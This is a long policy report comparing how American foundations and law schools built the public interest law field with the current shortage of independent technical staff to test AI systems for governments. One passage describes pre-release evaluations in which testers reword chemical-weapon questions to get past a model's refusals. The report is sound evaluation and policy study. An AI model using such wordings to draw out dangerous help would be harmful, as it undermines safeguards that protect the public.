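# What the public interest law movement teaches about building independent AI oversight staff

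## What is public interest law, and why compare it with AI oversight?

Public interest law is non-profit legal work for people or interests that otherwise lack representation. The term is American and dates from about 1970. Halpern, a founder of the Center for Law and Social Policy, one of the earliest public interest law organizations, reviewed the field's first five years in *Public Interest Law* (1976). He wrote that the field serves both people too disadvantaged to hire a lawyer and people whose shared interest is spread so thinly that none of them would think of hiring one. Work for either group needs a subsidy.

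A 1976 report by the Council for Public Interest Law gives a narrower definition, covering tax-exempt groups that spend much of their effort representing unrepresented interests, before courts or government agencies, on important questions of policy. Albiston (2018), in *Democracy, Civil Society, and Public Interest Law*, notes that scholars cite this definition widely. The Council was the trade association of the new public interest law centers, the non-profit organizations that employ lawyers to bring such cases. Trubek (2011), in *Public Interest Law*, suspects that the Council kept the definition narrow to set those centers apart when they asked for money. Liberals and conservatives have argued ever since about whose interests count.

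This report compares public interest law with AI oversight because both have faced a shortage of qualified staff. Governments now want engineers and scientists who can test powerful AI systems on the public's behalf, but the companies that build those systems can outbid them for almost anyone qualified. Public interest law faced a version of this problem sixty years ago, and American foundations, law schools and eventually Congress put money into solving it.

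### Legal aid, impact litigation and pro bono work

Legal aid gives poor people free legal help with everyday civil problems. *Securing Equal Justice for All* (Houseman and Perle, 2018) lists evictions, foreclosures, child support, domestic violence, and denied benefits as typical cases. If the lawyer wins an eviction case, the tenant keeps the apartment, but the landlord can still try the same thing with the tenant next door.

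Impact litigation challenges a general practice, such as how a landlord treats tenants, and lawyers choose a case because winning it would change a rule for many people. *Rights into Action* (Hershkoff and Hollander, 2000) describes the main tools. A test case sets a precedent that governs later cases, and a class action combines the claims of many people, often thousands, in one proceeding. A group can also file a "friend of the court" brief in someone else's lawsuit.

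The fight over the pesticide DDT shows how this works. In 1969 public interest lawyers assembled the scientific evidence against DDT and petitioned the Department of Agriculture to begin cancelling its registration. The Department had no procedure for petitions from citizens, and according to Halpern this one sat on a desk in the Secretary's office. The lawyers sued. A federal appeals court ruled that environmental groups could petition the Department and ask a court to review a refusal, and that their evidence was strong enough to require the Department to open proceedings. After a seven-month hearing, the Environmental Protection Agency, which had meanwhile taken over pesticide regulation, decided to cancel DDT's registration, and in December 1973 the court upheld the decision. The groups had won a ruling on one chemical and a right to petition that other groups could use.

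Pro bono work is free work by lawyers who otherwise practice commercially. The American Bar Association's model rules make it a professional responsibility of every lawyer to serve people who cannot pay. The term describes who does the work and who bears the cost, so it covers cases as different as eviction defenses and class actions. Pro bono has become one of the main sources of free representation in the United States, although Halpern thought in the 1970s that the large firms were already losing interest.

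### Why the public side is short of experts

Suppose a defective wheel costs each of a million truck owners $20, and a legal challenge that would fix the problem costs $200,000. The challenge would save the owners a hundred times what it costs. But no owner will spend $200,000 to recover $20, and each does best by waiting for someone else to pay. The manufacturer has the whole $20 million at stake and hires lawyers and engineers accordingly. These figures are invented, but Halpern gives a real example of the problem, the question of whether to warn owners about dangerous wheels on General Motors pickup trucks. He wrote that before public interest lawyers arrived, GM and the federal highway safety bureau would have settled the question between themselves.

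Economists call this a market failure. The legal work produces a positive externality, meaning it benefits people who did not pay for it, and markets supply too little of anything that does so. Cummings, in *The Pursuit of Legal Rights—and Beyond*, credits the legal scholar Joel Handler and his collaborators with defining public interest law in these terms. The Ford Foundation paid $500,000 for the study that developed the argument, and Trubek reports that it wanted a theoretical justification for the centers it was already funding. The argument holds even though its sponsor had a stake in the conclusion.

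Legal fees were large for citizen groups, even for environmentalists, who were among the better-off. The later phases of their lawsuit over the trans-Alaska oil pipeline took more than 4,000 hours of lawyers' time, about two years of full-time work for one person.

Public interest lawyers were short of technical experts as well as colleagues. Halpern observed that in agencies dealing with complex technology, a company could draw on the scientists and engineers it already employed, then retain "independent" ones to back them up. The public interest lawyer had to ask for donated help, and could ask only experts who were neither consulting for industry nor hoping to. In a small technical field, that may leave very few people.

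Counts of public interest lawyers in the field's early years are rough. *The Future of Public Interest Law* (Cummings 2011) adds 576 lawyers at 86 public interest organizations in 1975 to 2,660 in federally funded legal aid in 1972, for a total of about 0.7% of American lawyers. Halpern's figure of a few dozen excludes civil rights, civil liberties and poverty lawyers. A small share does not prove a shortage, because nobody knows what the right share would be. Differences in pay are more informative. In the early 1970s private firms paid about one and a half times what public interest employers did, and by 2004 firms of more than twenty lawyers paid roughly three times as much.

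The market-failure argument shows that a gap exists but does not establish who should fill it. Trubek recounts two early criticisms. The administrative law scholar Richard Stewart complained that public interest lawyers were self-appointed and answered to nobody. The law professor David Trubek, who was broadly sympathetic, pointed out that lawyers whose clients do not pay them are free to pursue their own politics. Putting the experts on the government payroll partly addresses both criticisms, since officials answer to an elected government, but it also gives that government power to influence what they report.

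AI poses much the same problem. A model that helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers could harm almost anybody, while the revenue goes to the developer. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that AI companies have far more of the talent because they can pay much higher salaries. He said investors fund those salaries because they expect the companies to build superintelligence and make trillions of dollars. He called the imbalance huge and expected any correction to take a long time. This is one witness's judgment rather than a count of staff, but it is consistent with the market-failure argument.

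Others have drawn this parallel for technologists in general. Freedman Consulting's *Here to There* (2018), a memo that grew partly out of research for Ford, lists market failure as a similarity between the two fields. It also lists differences. One that matters from the start is that a law degree makes it clear who is a lawyer, while no degree or standard test does the same for technologists.

### What technical AI oversight staff do

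Technical AI oversight staff are engineers and scientists who test AI systems, investigate them, or advise on AI rules on a government's behalf. In the United States, many of the testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Their British counterparts work at the AI Security Institute (AISI).

One task is to find out, before a company releases a new model, whether the model would help someone make a chemical weapon. In rough outline, chemists write questions whose answers would be useful to a person attempting it. Testers put these questions to the model many times, including in wordings meant to get past its refusals. Specialists grade the answers and compare them with what the same person could have learned from older models or an ordinary web search. The developer then receives the results and can add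 safeguards or hold the release.

Parts of this can be standardized. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed test that allows models to be compared) built through a partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it is meant to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, would grade models on data exclusive to its own platform. Keeping test data private helps because a model that met the questions during training can score well without having the skill.

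The rest takes judgment, so it depends on the quality of the staff. A low score may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the tester failed to draw it out, so a weak team will tend to report that things are safe. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argued that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. That requires people who can produce the evidence and people outside the company who can check it.

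Testers also need access to the model. A litigant can ask a court to compel an agency to act, as the DDT lawyers did, but testing new models in the United States depends largely on the developers' cooperation. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had settled on a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models but had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it.

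### Independent from whom?

Independence here means freedom to report unwelcome findings without losing pay, position or access. People often call a testing body or a law center "independent" without saying whether they mean from the regulated companies, the government of the day, or the funder. A position can easily have one of these kinds of independence and lack another.

CAISSI's staff, for example, draw federal salaries, so no AI company can dock their pay, though a company can withhold a model. They are much less protected from the White House. In *AP sources* (2026), PBS News described CAISSI as "an independent division" of its department, but carried an Associated Press report that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The ABC News version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the unit is tiny, has no permanent leader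 and has stopped publishing its research. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, had already relayed in June that the administration told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and none of it shows that anyone changed a test result. Still, testers who cannot publish have lost their most direct way of telling the public something unwelcome.

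A partner at a corporate law firm who represents an environmental group for free isn't paid by a ministry and doesn't need a foundation to renew a grant. But the firm depends on fees from companies, possibly including the ones the group would like to sue. Halpern reported that people saw this conflict of interest as a significant barrier to pro bono work. An outside AI testing firm that also sells services to AI developers would have a similar conflict of interest.

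A law center funded by foundation grants has the opposite problem. It can sue both companies and agencies, neither of which sets its budget, but the foundation does. Halpern described grants that ran for a year or two at a time, and some of his contemporaries distrusted the foundations enough to set up ordinary partnerships and charge citizen groups modest fees, which came in slowly. Ford tried to limit its own influence. According to Hershkoff and Hollander, it funded organizations and let them choose their lawsuits. That arrangement protects a center's choice of cases but doesn't help if the grant ends.

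Most public interest lawyers work outside government and many sue it, whereas the AI oversight staff discussed here work inside it. The law centers' experience is therefore most relevant to dependence on funders. Legal aid after 1965, when it began taking federal money, is a closer precedent for dependence on the government in power.

### The field before 1965

Before that date legal aid was local, private and badly underfunded. It began in New York in 1876 with a society for German immigrants, which started serving all the city's poor in 1889, and it spread from city to city with no common standards. Houseman and Perle count 236 organizations by 1965, with just over 400 full-time lawyers and a combined budget of a little over $5 million. In 1963 the Los Angeles program had about $120,000 for more than 450,000 poor people, about 27 cents each. Lawyers there and elsewhere had little time for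 each client. They rarely went to court and almost never appealed, so their work did not change the law.

Two national organizations instead took cases to change the law: the American Civil Liberties Union, founded in 1920, and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), which Thurgood Marshall founded in 1940. LDF's *Newspaper clipping announcing the incorporation* reproduces a notice of fewer than 60 words that gave little sign of this aim. It said the new body would give free legal aid to "worthy negroes" who had suffered injustice because of their race. In 1954 LDF won *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court declared segregated public schools unconstitutional. In 1963 the Court stopped Virginia from using its rules against soliciting clients to shut down the NAACP's desegregation lawsuits, and described such litigation as "a form of political expression". People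 with a grievance about drug safety, broadcasting or pollution had no comparable organizations. By Halpern's account, the agencies in charge of those matters were used to hearing only from the industries they regulated.

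## How did foundations create the public interest law centers?

Foundations paid first for pilot projects in legal aid, then for civil rights litigation groups, and from about 1970 for centers that sued over the environment, consumer protection and the conduct of government agencies. The Ford Foundation, the world's richest by the mid-1950s, led at each stage.

### The pilot projects

In 1962 the Ford Foundation gave the National Legal Aid and Defender Association $2.6 million to open offices that defended poor people accused of crimes. A few months later, in *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the Supreme Court held that criminal defendants have a right to a lawyer even if they cannot pay for one. On the civil side, Ford's "Gray Areas" program against urban poverty paid for centers that helped poor people with housing, schooling and government benefits. The foundation's own account, *Ford Foundation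 Grantees and the Pursuit of Justice*, calls these centers the model for the federal legal services program. It dates Gray Areas to 1965, but Hershkoff and Hollander put it in the early 1960s. The earlier date makes more sense, since federal money for legal aid began in 1965.

In these projects, Ford funded small working examples of what government later funded on a large scale. A 1965 grant, made for a different purpose, helped set up the Center on Social Welfare Policy and Law, where Edward Sparer and his colleagues looked for test cases that would change the whole welfare system. They also advised lawyers in neighborhood legal aid offices, who had little time for such cases.

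### Why Ford turned to lawsuits

The Ford Foundation had mostly avoided the subject of race. *Big Philanthropy and Social Justice*, a Rockefeller Archive Center history based on Ford's files, describes how that changed. In 1965 Christopher Edley, a lawyer and Ford's first Black program officer, argued that the foundation should help put the new Civil Rights Act into practice. He visited the main protest organizations, including Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, and judged none of them capable of leading the movement. He secured a modest grant for the long-established NAACP. McGeorge Bundy, who came from the White House to run Ford in 1966, went much further. Grants relating to Black Americans rose from 2.5% of Ford's domestic program spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970.

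Most of this money did not go to lawyers. The largest recipient among the civil rights groups was the National Urban League, which worked on jobs, training and housing. Ford also funded a protest organization, giving $475,000 in 1967 to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality, partly to register voters in Black neighborhoods. Within months the city elected Carl Stokes, a Black candidate, as mayor, and critics accused Ford of swinging the vote. Congress opened hearings on foundations in February 1969 and questioned Bundy about the grant. Ford never gave the Congress of Racial Equality another grant. By 1970 the Ford staff who worked on race had settled on litigation and on investment in minority businesses.

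Lawsuits appealed to foundation staff because they were orderly. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the staff hoped that legal action would make protest less necessary. Lawsuits also looked cheap. In a 1976 evaluation for Ford, Robert McKay wrote that the litigation dollar "tends to buy more than the community development dollar", since one test case can cover a large group of people while housing programs have to pay for each house. That comparison is only fair if winning a case settles the matter, but Hershkoff and Hollander found that reforming schools or mental hospitals through the courts took years of further proceedings to enforce the rulings.

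### The founding grants

The Ford Foundation used the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF) as its template. In 1967 Ford began giving LDF long-term core support, meaning money for the whole organization rather than a named project. Between 1968 and 1972 it provided start-up money for seven more civil rights groups, among them the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund (MALDEF), the Native American Rights Fund, the Puerto Rican Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Women's Law Fund. The new groups adopted LDF's form but not always its aims. John Echohawk, who directed the Native American Rights Fund, said equality and civil rights were not at the top of its agenda. The group sued to protect tribes and enforce their treaties.

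The environmental and general centers followed, starting in 1970. The table combines figures from the Rockefeller Archive Center and the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of conservative donors.

| Recipient | Ford money | Date |
|---|---|---|
| LDF | $1 million for a national office on the rights of the poor | 1966 |
| LDF | $1.15 million in general support | 1969 |
| Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) | $410,000 to start, $2.6 million in all | 1970 to 1977 |
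| Native American Rights Fund | $1.2 million | 1972 |
| Environmental Defense Fund | $994,000 | 1971 to 1977 |
| Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund | $603,000 | 1971 to 1977 |
| Center for Law in the Public Interest, California | $1.6 million | 1970s |

Smaller foundations sometimes took the first risk. The Center for Law and Social Policy (CLASP) spent its first six months rent-free in the house of one of its four lawyers. Halpern, one of the four, recalled that they nearly gave up several times. Start-up grants from a few of the more adventurous small foundations kept them going, and they won early cases over DDT and the Alaska pipeline. The Ford Foundation made its large grant only after a year, when the center had already used other funders' money to show that the idea could work.

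The Ford Foundation's *Law and Justice* (1974) reports that the foundation had spent $9.2 million on eleven such centers since 1970, or roughly $200,000 a year for each. It also describes a five-year, $30 million commitment to a single new organization, the Police Foundation, so the law centers were a fairly small item even within Ford's work on justice. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ethnic Rights Lawsuits* reports that civil rights litigation groups received about $18 million between 1967 and 1975. The $9.2 million and $18 million cover slightly different years, but together they come close to the Rockefeller Archive Center's total of nearly $31 million by 1976. They suggest that about two-thirds of the money went to civil rights groups, although the environmental centers are better known today.

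### Ford's safeguards, and what they cost

Ford had reason to be nervous about these grants. In the spring of 1969, soon after Bundy appeared before Congress, the chairman of the House committee that writes tax law sent him two letters asking about allegations that Ford planned to fund a "novel approach" to environmental law. The following year, the Internal Revenue Service briefly questioned whether such centers could be tax-exempt.

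Sabin's *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015) uses the archives of the Ford Foundation and NRDC to trace how Ford protected itself. Ford appointed an advisory committee of four eminent lawyers: William Gossett, Bernard Segal, Orison Marden and Whitney North Seymour Sr. Bundy regularly came to their meetings. The committee passed judgment on each center's board and on its litigation committee, the internal panel that reviewed lawsuits. A trustee or congressman who thought the centers were reckless therefore had to argue with four respected members of the bar. Gordon Harrison, who ran Ford's environmental grants, said these advisers helped "tranquilize the doubters".

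Ford also influenced who ran the centers. It forced a group of young Yale-trained lawyers and a circle of established New York attorneys to merge, forming NRDC. It tried and failed to merge CLASP into the National Legal Aid and Defender Association, then withheld its grant until CLASP added more establishment lawyers to its board. One of CLASP's founders, Bruce Terris, chaired the Democratic Party's committee in Washington, D.C., and Ford pressed him to give up either that post or the center. He left for private practice before the first grant arrived.

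Victor Yannacone, a combative lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, complained that the group had pushed him out to please Ford. He had quarreled with his colleagues about many other things, so Ford may not have been the deciding factor. But notes from a December 1969 meeting at Ford show that the staff distrusted him as a man who "could not be advised, guided or controlled".

This evidence is compatible with the statement by Hershkoff and Hollander, in a volume published by Ford, that grantees chose their own lawsuits. Sabin found that Ford's influence was greatest when the organizations were being founded. Grantees were free to choose their cases, but Ford had already helped to select the people who chose them, and a funder that has approved the board and the litigation committee has little need to interfere with individual cases.

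The harm from such an arrangement is hard to measure, because it consists largely of lawsuits nobody proposed and lawyers nobody hired. Some people refused to accept it. Marian Wright Edelman, whose Washington Research Project later became the Children's Defense Fund, complained that it took "Arthur Goldberg as chairman of your board to get two cents". (Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, had helped CLASP recruit its trustees.) She avoided Ford and collected smaller grants from many foundations so that none of them could cripple her organization by withdrawing. Ralph Nader's Public Citizen, which started a litigation group in 1972, decided not to rely on foundations and supported itself with individual donations and sales of its publications.

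The centers that accepted Ford's terms became less independent of their funder. In return, they got some protection from hostile officials, which made them more independent of the government.

### Three studies: a rationale and a search for money

Ford also backed three publications about the field, which Freedman Consulting counts among Ford's major investments in public interest law. Harrison and his colleague Sanford Jaffe, who were making the grants, wrote the first, "Public Interest Law Firms: New Voices for New Constituencies." It appeared in the American Bar Association's journal in 1972 and made the case for the centers to practicing lawyers, who might otherwise have treated them as troublemakers. Ford issued a report under nearly the same title in February 1973.

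The Ford Foundation's 1974 report summarizes the rationale for the centers as five purposes. The centers would hold public agencies to what the legislature had intended, help agencies carry out their programs, open up information and procedures to the public, secure rights and benefits for people who couldn't claim them alone, and strengthen the field itself. These aims are moderate enough that a Republican businessman could agree with nearly all of them, and most concern how agencies make decisions, not what they should decide.

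The second study, *Balancing the Scales of Justice* (1976), by the Council for Public Interest Law, dealt with money. Trubek's *Social Justice Advocacy and Innovation* (2018) says that the American Bar Association sponsored the Council and three foundations, including Ford, funded it. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Invents Advocacy Philanthropy* instead describes the Council as Ford's own creation, meant to coordinate legal activism on the left. Either way, the Council's job was partly to help the centers find funds and gain acceptance.

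By then the centers needed a plan for replacing Ford's money. Halpern had already written that the foundations would soon reassess their commitments and that the field had to find new subsidies. One possibility was a fee award, in which a court orders the losing side to pay the winner's lawyers. But when Halpern wrote, the tax authorities did not yet allow tax-exempt centers to accept fees, and in 1975 the Supreme Court refused to award them to the environmental groups in the Alaska pipeline case. Another possibility was a voluntary tax on the legal profession, which Chesterfield Smith had proposed as president of the American Bar Association. Neither source was dependable, because the centers did not control the judges, officials and organized bar whose decisions would determine the funding.

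The economist Burton Weisbrod and the legal scholar Joel Handler proposed the third study to Ford in May 1972 and published it with Neil Komesar in 1978 as *Public Interest Law: An Economic and Institutional Analysis*. The book is the source of the market-failure argument. Ford had already been funding NRDC and CLASP for about two years when the proposal arrived, and for eight when the book came out, so the study could not have guided its decision to start funding them.

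Handler was also close to his subject. In March 1977 he sent Ford a report on CLASP, which Sabin cites as an example of the foundation's monitoring. A small circle of people funded, ran and evaluated the centers.

### One center over forty years

The Center for Public Representation in Madison, Wisconsin, shows what founders could do with the model without a long-term grant from Ford, the movement's main funder. Louise Trubek, the center's first director, has written its history from board minutes, annual reports and interviews. She writes as an insider, but she is frank about money.

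Trubek and George Bunn, the dean of the University of Wisconsin Law School, opened the center in early 1974. They wanted one organization to serve as a law firm that spoke for unrepresented groups before state agencies, a clinic for the school's students and a research unit. They set it up as a separate non-profit with its own board. The state provided most of the law school's budget, and lawyers who annoyed state officials might have put that money at risk. Trubek reports that the school never pressed the center to drop a controversial issue, and thinks the separation probably helped.

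The center was short of money from the start. By 1974 the national foundations were losing interest in new centers, and talks with the Clark Foundation in New York produced no funding. The center opened on three smaller grants: one from a university committee for a conference, one from a state criminal justice council for a project on former prisoners, and one from a national council that promoted law school clinics. None covered general running costs. Staff worked unpaid when there was no grant for a project, and in 1978 Trubek's salary fell by 45%.

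The center's early work included helping state regulators. Its lawyers represented the League of Women Voters, which worked with the state's banking commissioner on rules against sex discrimination in lending. They also wrote a pamphlet on credit law that needed a second printing of 20,000 copies. When the insurance commissioner considered new protections for elderly people buying policies to supplement Medicare, the center provided supporting testimony. He later said that knowing the center would back him had been crucial to his decision to go ahead.

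Income reached $308,000 in 1977, with about a quarter from the law school and the rest from grants and contracts. In 1984 it was $363,000. Government grants provided 41% of that and the law school 20%. The rest came from foundations, individual donors, fee awards, training courses and sales of publications, including do-it-yourself wills. By 1989 income had passed $1 million, largely because of government health programs.

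The center was challenging state agencies while taking a large part of its income from government. Trubek says its reputation and low costs allowed it to do both. Wisconsin's tradition of open government surely helped, and a less tolerant state might have made the center choose between the two.

The staff often built a service and then gave it to another organization so they wouldn't have to keep raising money for it. An insurance hotline for the elderly moved to the insurance commissioner's office. A program that trained local people to advise their elderly neighbors on benefits went to a statewide seniors' organization. Many of these services survived, but giving them away left the center short of stable funding.

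From the 1980s on, money for clinics grew while money for independent advocacy shrank. In 1995–96 the center received $206,000 in federal funds for clinical teaching, about twice what the law school contributed. When Congress ended that program in 1997, the school took over some of the lawyers' salaries and other positions disappeared. The lawyers who stayed had steadier jobs but worked under more faculty control.

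In the early 2000s the school closed the downtown office and renamed the organization the Economic Justice Institute. Its new bylaws said its purpose was to support the law school's clinics. The founders had created a separate firm so that its lawyers could safely offend the state government, but thirty years later the people it served were still represented only by lawyers who worked for a state university.

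### Ford or the civil rights movement?

The centers took their method from the civil rights movement. Over a quarter of a century, LDF had shown that a small group of specialists could change the law through a planned series of cases, and Ford's new civil rights groups deliberately copied it. Environmental lawyers borrowed from it too. In 1968 the Yale group that later helped form NRDC drafted a plan for an "Environmental Legal Defense Fund", citing the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union and Ralph Nader as models. One of LDF's directors joined NRDC's first board.

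The movement also opened the courts and agencies to other groups. In 1966 a church organization that objected to a racist television station in Mississippi won a decision that gave listeners the right to take part in the station's license proceedings. CLASP's founders relied on that decision when they applied to the Ford Foundation four years later.

Funders had influenced the movement's choice of methods long before Ford arrived. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis, whose work the Rockefeller Archive Center discusses, argues that between the 1920s and 1940s money from the Garland Fund drew the NAACP away from its campaign against lynching and toward education. She calls this "movement capture". It can't fully explain the later preference for litigation, because the NAACP had a large membership and other options. *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), from the foundation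 watchdog NCRP, notes that the NAACP rarely called on its members for direct action and concentrated on the courts. Ford then reinforced that preference across the movement by what it declined to fund. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, one of the more radical groups, never received a Ford grant.

Ford made the largest difference to how many centers there were and how quickly they appeared. According to the Institute for Research on Poverty's summary of their work, Handler and his colleagues concluded that charity-supported centers multiplied in the early 1970s largely with Ford's money. Some centers would have existed without it. The Environmental Defense Fund, founded in 1967, was fighting DDT in court before the grants listed above, and CLASP survived its first year without Ford. But without a large funder, more centers would probably have depended on one project grant after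 another, as the center in Madison did. Even that center received some Ford money indirectly, through the national council that made one of its three initial grants.

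## How did law schools come to supply public interest lawyers?

The centers that Ford paid for needed lawyers, and so did the legal aid offices that began receiving federal money in 1965. For a law student to make a career of this work, she first has to come across it and want to do it. When she graduates, somebody has to have the money to hire and train her. Then she has to stay even though private firms pay more, which is hard if she can't repay her student loans on her salary.

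In the 1950s most law schools did little to prepare students for public interest work. Students spent three years reading court decisions and could qualify without ever meeting a client. According to the *Clinical Legal Education in the United States of America Time Line*, about 25 schools had a program modeled on a legal aid clinic. Students ran many of these outside the curriculum. Few schools had a clinic in the modern sense, where supervised students represent real clients for credit.

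### Two false starts

William Pincus did more than anyone else to change this. He was a former civil servant who had earned his law degree at night school. In the *Transcription of the Oral History Interview with Bill Pincus* (2000), he remembers war veterans listening in class to a bright young professor who had very little experience of anything. The students would all get licenses to practice law without having practiced any. Pincus later joined the Ford Foundation, which gave him its backlog of applications from law professors, enough to line his office walls four or five feet high. He noticed that hardly any of the professors explained what the public would get for the money.

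In 1958 Pincus and Emery Brownell, who ran the national legal aid association, saw that law students could get the experience they lacked by working in understaffed legal aid offices. Ford paid for a National Council on Legal Clinics, which gave about $500,000 to nineteen law schools over six years. Pincus thought the results were weak. The schools sent students to legal aid offices that couldn't keep up with their own cases, and nobody supervised the students.

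He refused to recommend a second grant unless the Association of American Law Schools took over the project, because he wanted to change the schools and not just help legal aid. The association accepted the money but objected to the word "clinics," so the project became the Council on Education in Professional Responsibility. It gave about $290,000 to 21 schools between 1965 and 1968, and half of its grants were for summer internships. After nine years, most of the schools still weren't teaching this work themselves.

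### CLEPR's terms

In 1968 Edward Levi of the University of Chicago asked McGeorge Bundy to release Pincus from Ford and fund the project properly. Pincus wanted $10 million, enough time to spend it well, and an organization with its own board. Ford agreed to fund it for five years and promised to support it for another five. The new organization, the Council on Legal Education for Professional Responsibility (CLEPR), never had more than seven staff.

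CLEPR defined clinical education as "lawyer-client experience, under law school supervision, for credit." Pincus cared most about credit, which he called "the currency of the realm." When the University of Chicago's law faculty refused to give credit for clinical work, he told them he would recommend a grant anyway if they stopped giving credit for their other courses.

CLEPR's grants ran for two years, covering nearly all of a clinic's costs in the first year and half in the second. After that, the school had to pay for everything. Pincus reasoned that universities would accept other people's money forever but spend their own only on things they meant to keep. Ferren (1980), in *Prefatory Remark*, a tribute to Pincus, counts 209 grants to 107 schools by 1978, worth more than $6.5 million in total. The average grant was about $31,000.

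CLEPR also checked how schools used its grants, which Pincus said foundations almost never did. One school sent the same progress report twice without changing the dates. CLEPR stopped paying schools that broke their promises, and one university president threatened to sue. The staff could be this strict because they worked on one subject and handled at most a few dozen grants a year. Pincus also held conferences at golf resorts, far from any city, so that professors who disliked clinics would have to stay and listen to the people who ran them.

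CLEPR funded elite law schools from the start. Harvard, Duke and Northwestern were among its first nine grant recipients in January 1969, and Yale followed in April. Even the University of Chicago received a grant in 1978. Pincus recalled starting with lesser-known schools, such as Washburn in Kansas and Willamette in Oregon, because the elite schools wouldn't give academic credit, but Washburn's first listed grant came in 1970 and Willamette's in 1971. CLEPR may have funded elite schools so early partly because Bundy had advised giving some money away quickly, even to imperfect programs, so that schools would take CLEPR seriously as a funder. But Pincus was right that CLEPR went well beyond the schools that foundations usually favored.

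### How fast did clinics spread?

The usual account is that 12 law schools gave credit for clinical work in 1968 and 125 of 147 did so in 1972. Other counts from the period measure slightly different things.

| Date | Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 12 schools | Credit for clinical work | Philanthropy Roundtable |
| 1968 | 25 programs | Clinical programs that gave credit | *Time Line* |
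| 1970 | 80 programs | Clinical programs that gave credit | *Time Line* |
| 1970–71 | 100 schools, 204 programs | Clinical programs that schools reported | Leleiko |
| 1972 | 125 of 147 schools | Credit for clinical work | Philanthropy Roundtable |
| 1973 | Five-sixths of 151 schools | Schools putting substantial money of their own into clinics | *Time Line* |
| 1977–78 | 131 schools, 470 programs | Clinical programs that schools reported | Leleiko |

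*The Opportunity to be Different and Equal* (Leleiko, 1980) provides a scholarly check on these numbers, with figures from a national survey of clinics. The 1972 number falls between its two figures. The starting number is less certain. Twelve schools could have run 25 programs between them, but the two figures may also come from different definitions of a clinic. Rothstein's *What Law Clinics Left Behind* repeats the count of 12 and 125, but her article and the Philanthropy Roundtable's both cite the same book, by the political scientist Steven Teles, so they are not independent counts. The evidence supports saying that clinics went from a small minority of schools to a large majority in about five years, but it is not precise enough to call the growth "tenfold".

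CLEPR had help. Students can't represent people in court unless the state lets them, and before 1957 only one state had a program for this. By 1973, 42 of the 51 American jurisdictions had adopted student practice rules. Students were also demanding change. Rothstein quotes the chairman of the law schools' association, who warned in 1968 that law students were "reaching the point of open revolt," and she argues that faculties came to see clinics as a convenient concession. Pincus thought the unrest "might have helped a bit," since universities had become afraid of their students. (The ones he met at Stanford told him they didn't need supervision in their clinic. He suggested that they would really like to pay their tuition and come back later for the degree.)

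Protest made deans willing to try clinics. CLEPR's money lowered the cost of trying them, and the conditions on its grants led many schools to create supervised courses rather than more summer internships.

### How clinics became permanent

The declining grants led schools to fund clinics from their ordinary budgets, which Pincus considered his most important achievement. Congress provided another $1 million for clinics in 1978. CLEPR closed the following year, and Pincus had it legally dissolved so that nobody could use its name for something else.

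Clinics also needed permanent teachers. At some schools, the tenured professors voted on how to run the clinic while its teachers had no vote. Schools gradually gave clinical teachers professors' titles, invited them to faculty meetings and let some vote. Tenure was harder to get. Leleiko, who oversaw the clinics at New York University, explained that schools awarded it largely for articles analyzing court decisions, which clinical teachers had little reason to write. He thought clinical teachers needed the protection of tenure more than most, because they were a minority on every faculty.

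There was a long argument at the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, over job security for clinical teachers. The teachers' association, the Clinical Legal Education Association (CLEA), told the accreditors that if clinicians could have academic freedom without secure jobs, then nobody needed tenure.

*Measuring the Impacts of Experiential Legal Education* (Kuehn and Joy, 2024), a review of research on clinics and similar courses, describes how slowly accreditation rules came to require practical training. The 1977 standards required schools to offer training in professional skills but didn't make students take it. From 2005 every student had to receive "substantial instruction" in lawyering skills, which at first meant a single credit hour. In 2014 the requirement rose to six. Simulated cases and outside placements count toward the six, so a student can still graduate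 without representing anyone. By 2014 most schools had been running clinics for forty years, and budgets and staff, rather than accreditation rules, had kept them open.

Opponents of a stricter rule say that clinics are expensive and that the rule would raise tuition. Robert Kuehn replied in an article that data from 2022–23 show schools could give every student a place in a clinic without raising tuition, according to WashU Law's summary, *Professor Bob Kuehn Authors Article for Clinical Legal Education Association*.

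### The first job and the student loans

A clinic gives a student some experience, but a small center with one or two grants may still be unable to hire her. Fellowships address this by paying her salary with money from outside the center. The federal government funded the Reginald Heber Smith fellowships, named after the man who wrote *Justice and the Poor* (1919).

Private money pays for other fellowships, including the Skadden fellowships, named after a corporate law firm, and those of the non-profit Equal Justice Works. The host organization gets a lawyer it couldn't otherwise afford, but it has to find the money for her salary when the fellowship ends.

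Many law schools also help graduates repay their loans while they stay in low-paid public interest work, and a federal program now forgives some of the same debt. Suppose a graduate takes home $4,000 a month and owes $1,200 a month in loan payments. If the school pays $1,000 of that, she has $3,800 to live on instead of $2,800. She is still far worse off than her friends at corporate firms, but she may be able to afford to stay in public interest work.

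Fellows and borrowers who stay in the field might have stayed without the money. A fellowship with many applicants can pick the people most likely to stay. A fair test would compare the winners with the finalists who narrowly missed out.

### Does training create commitment?

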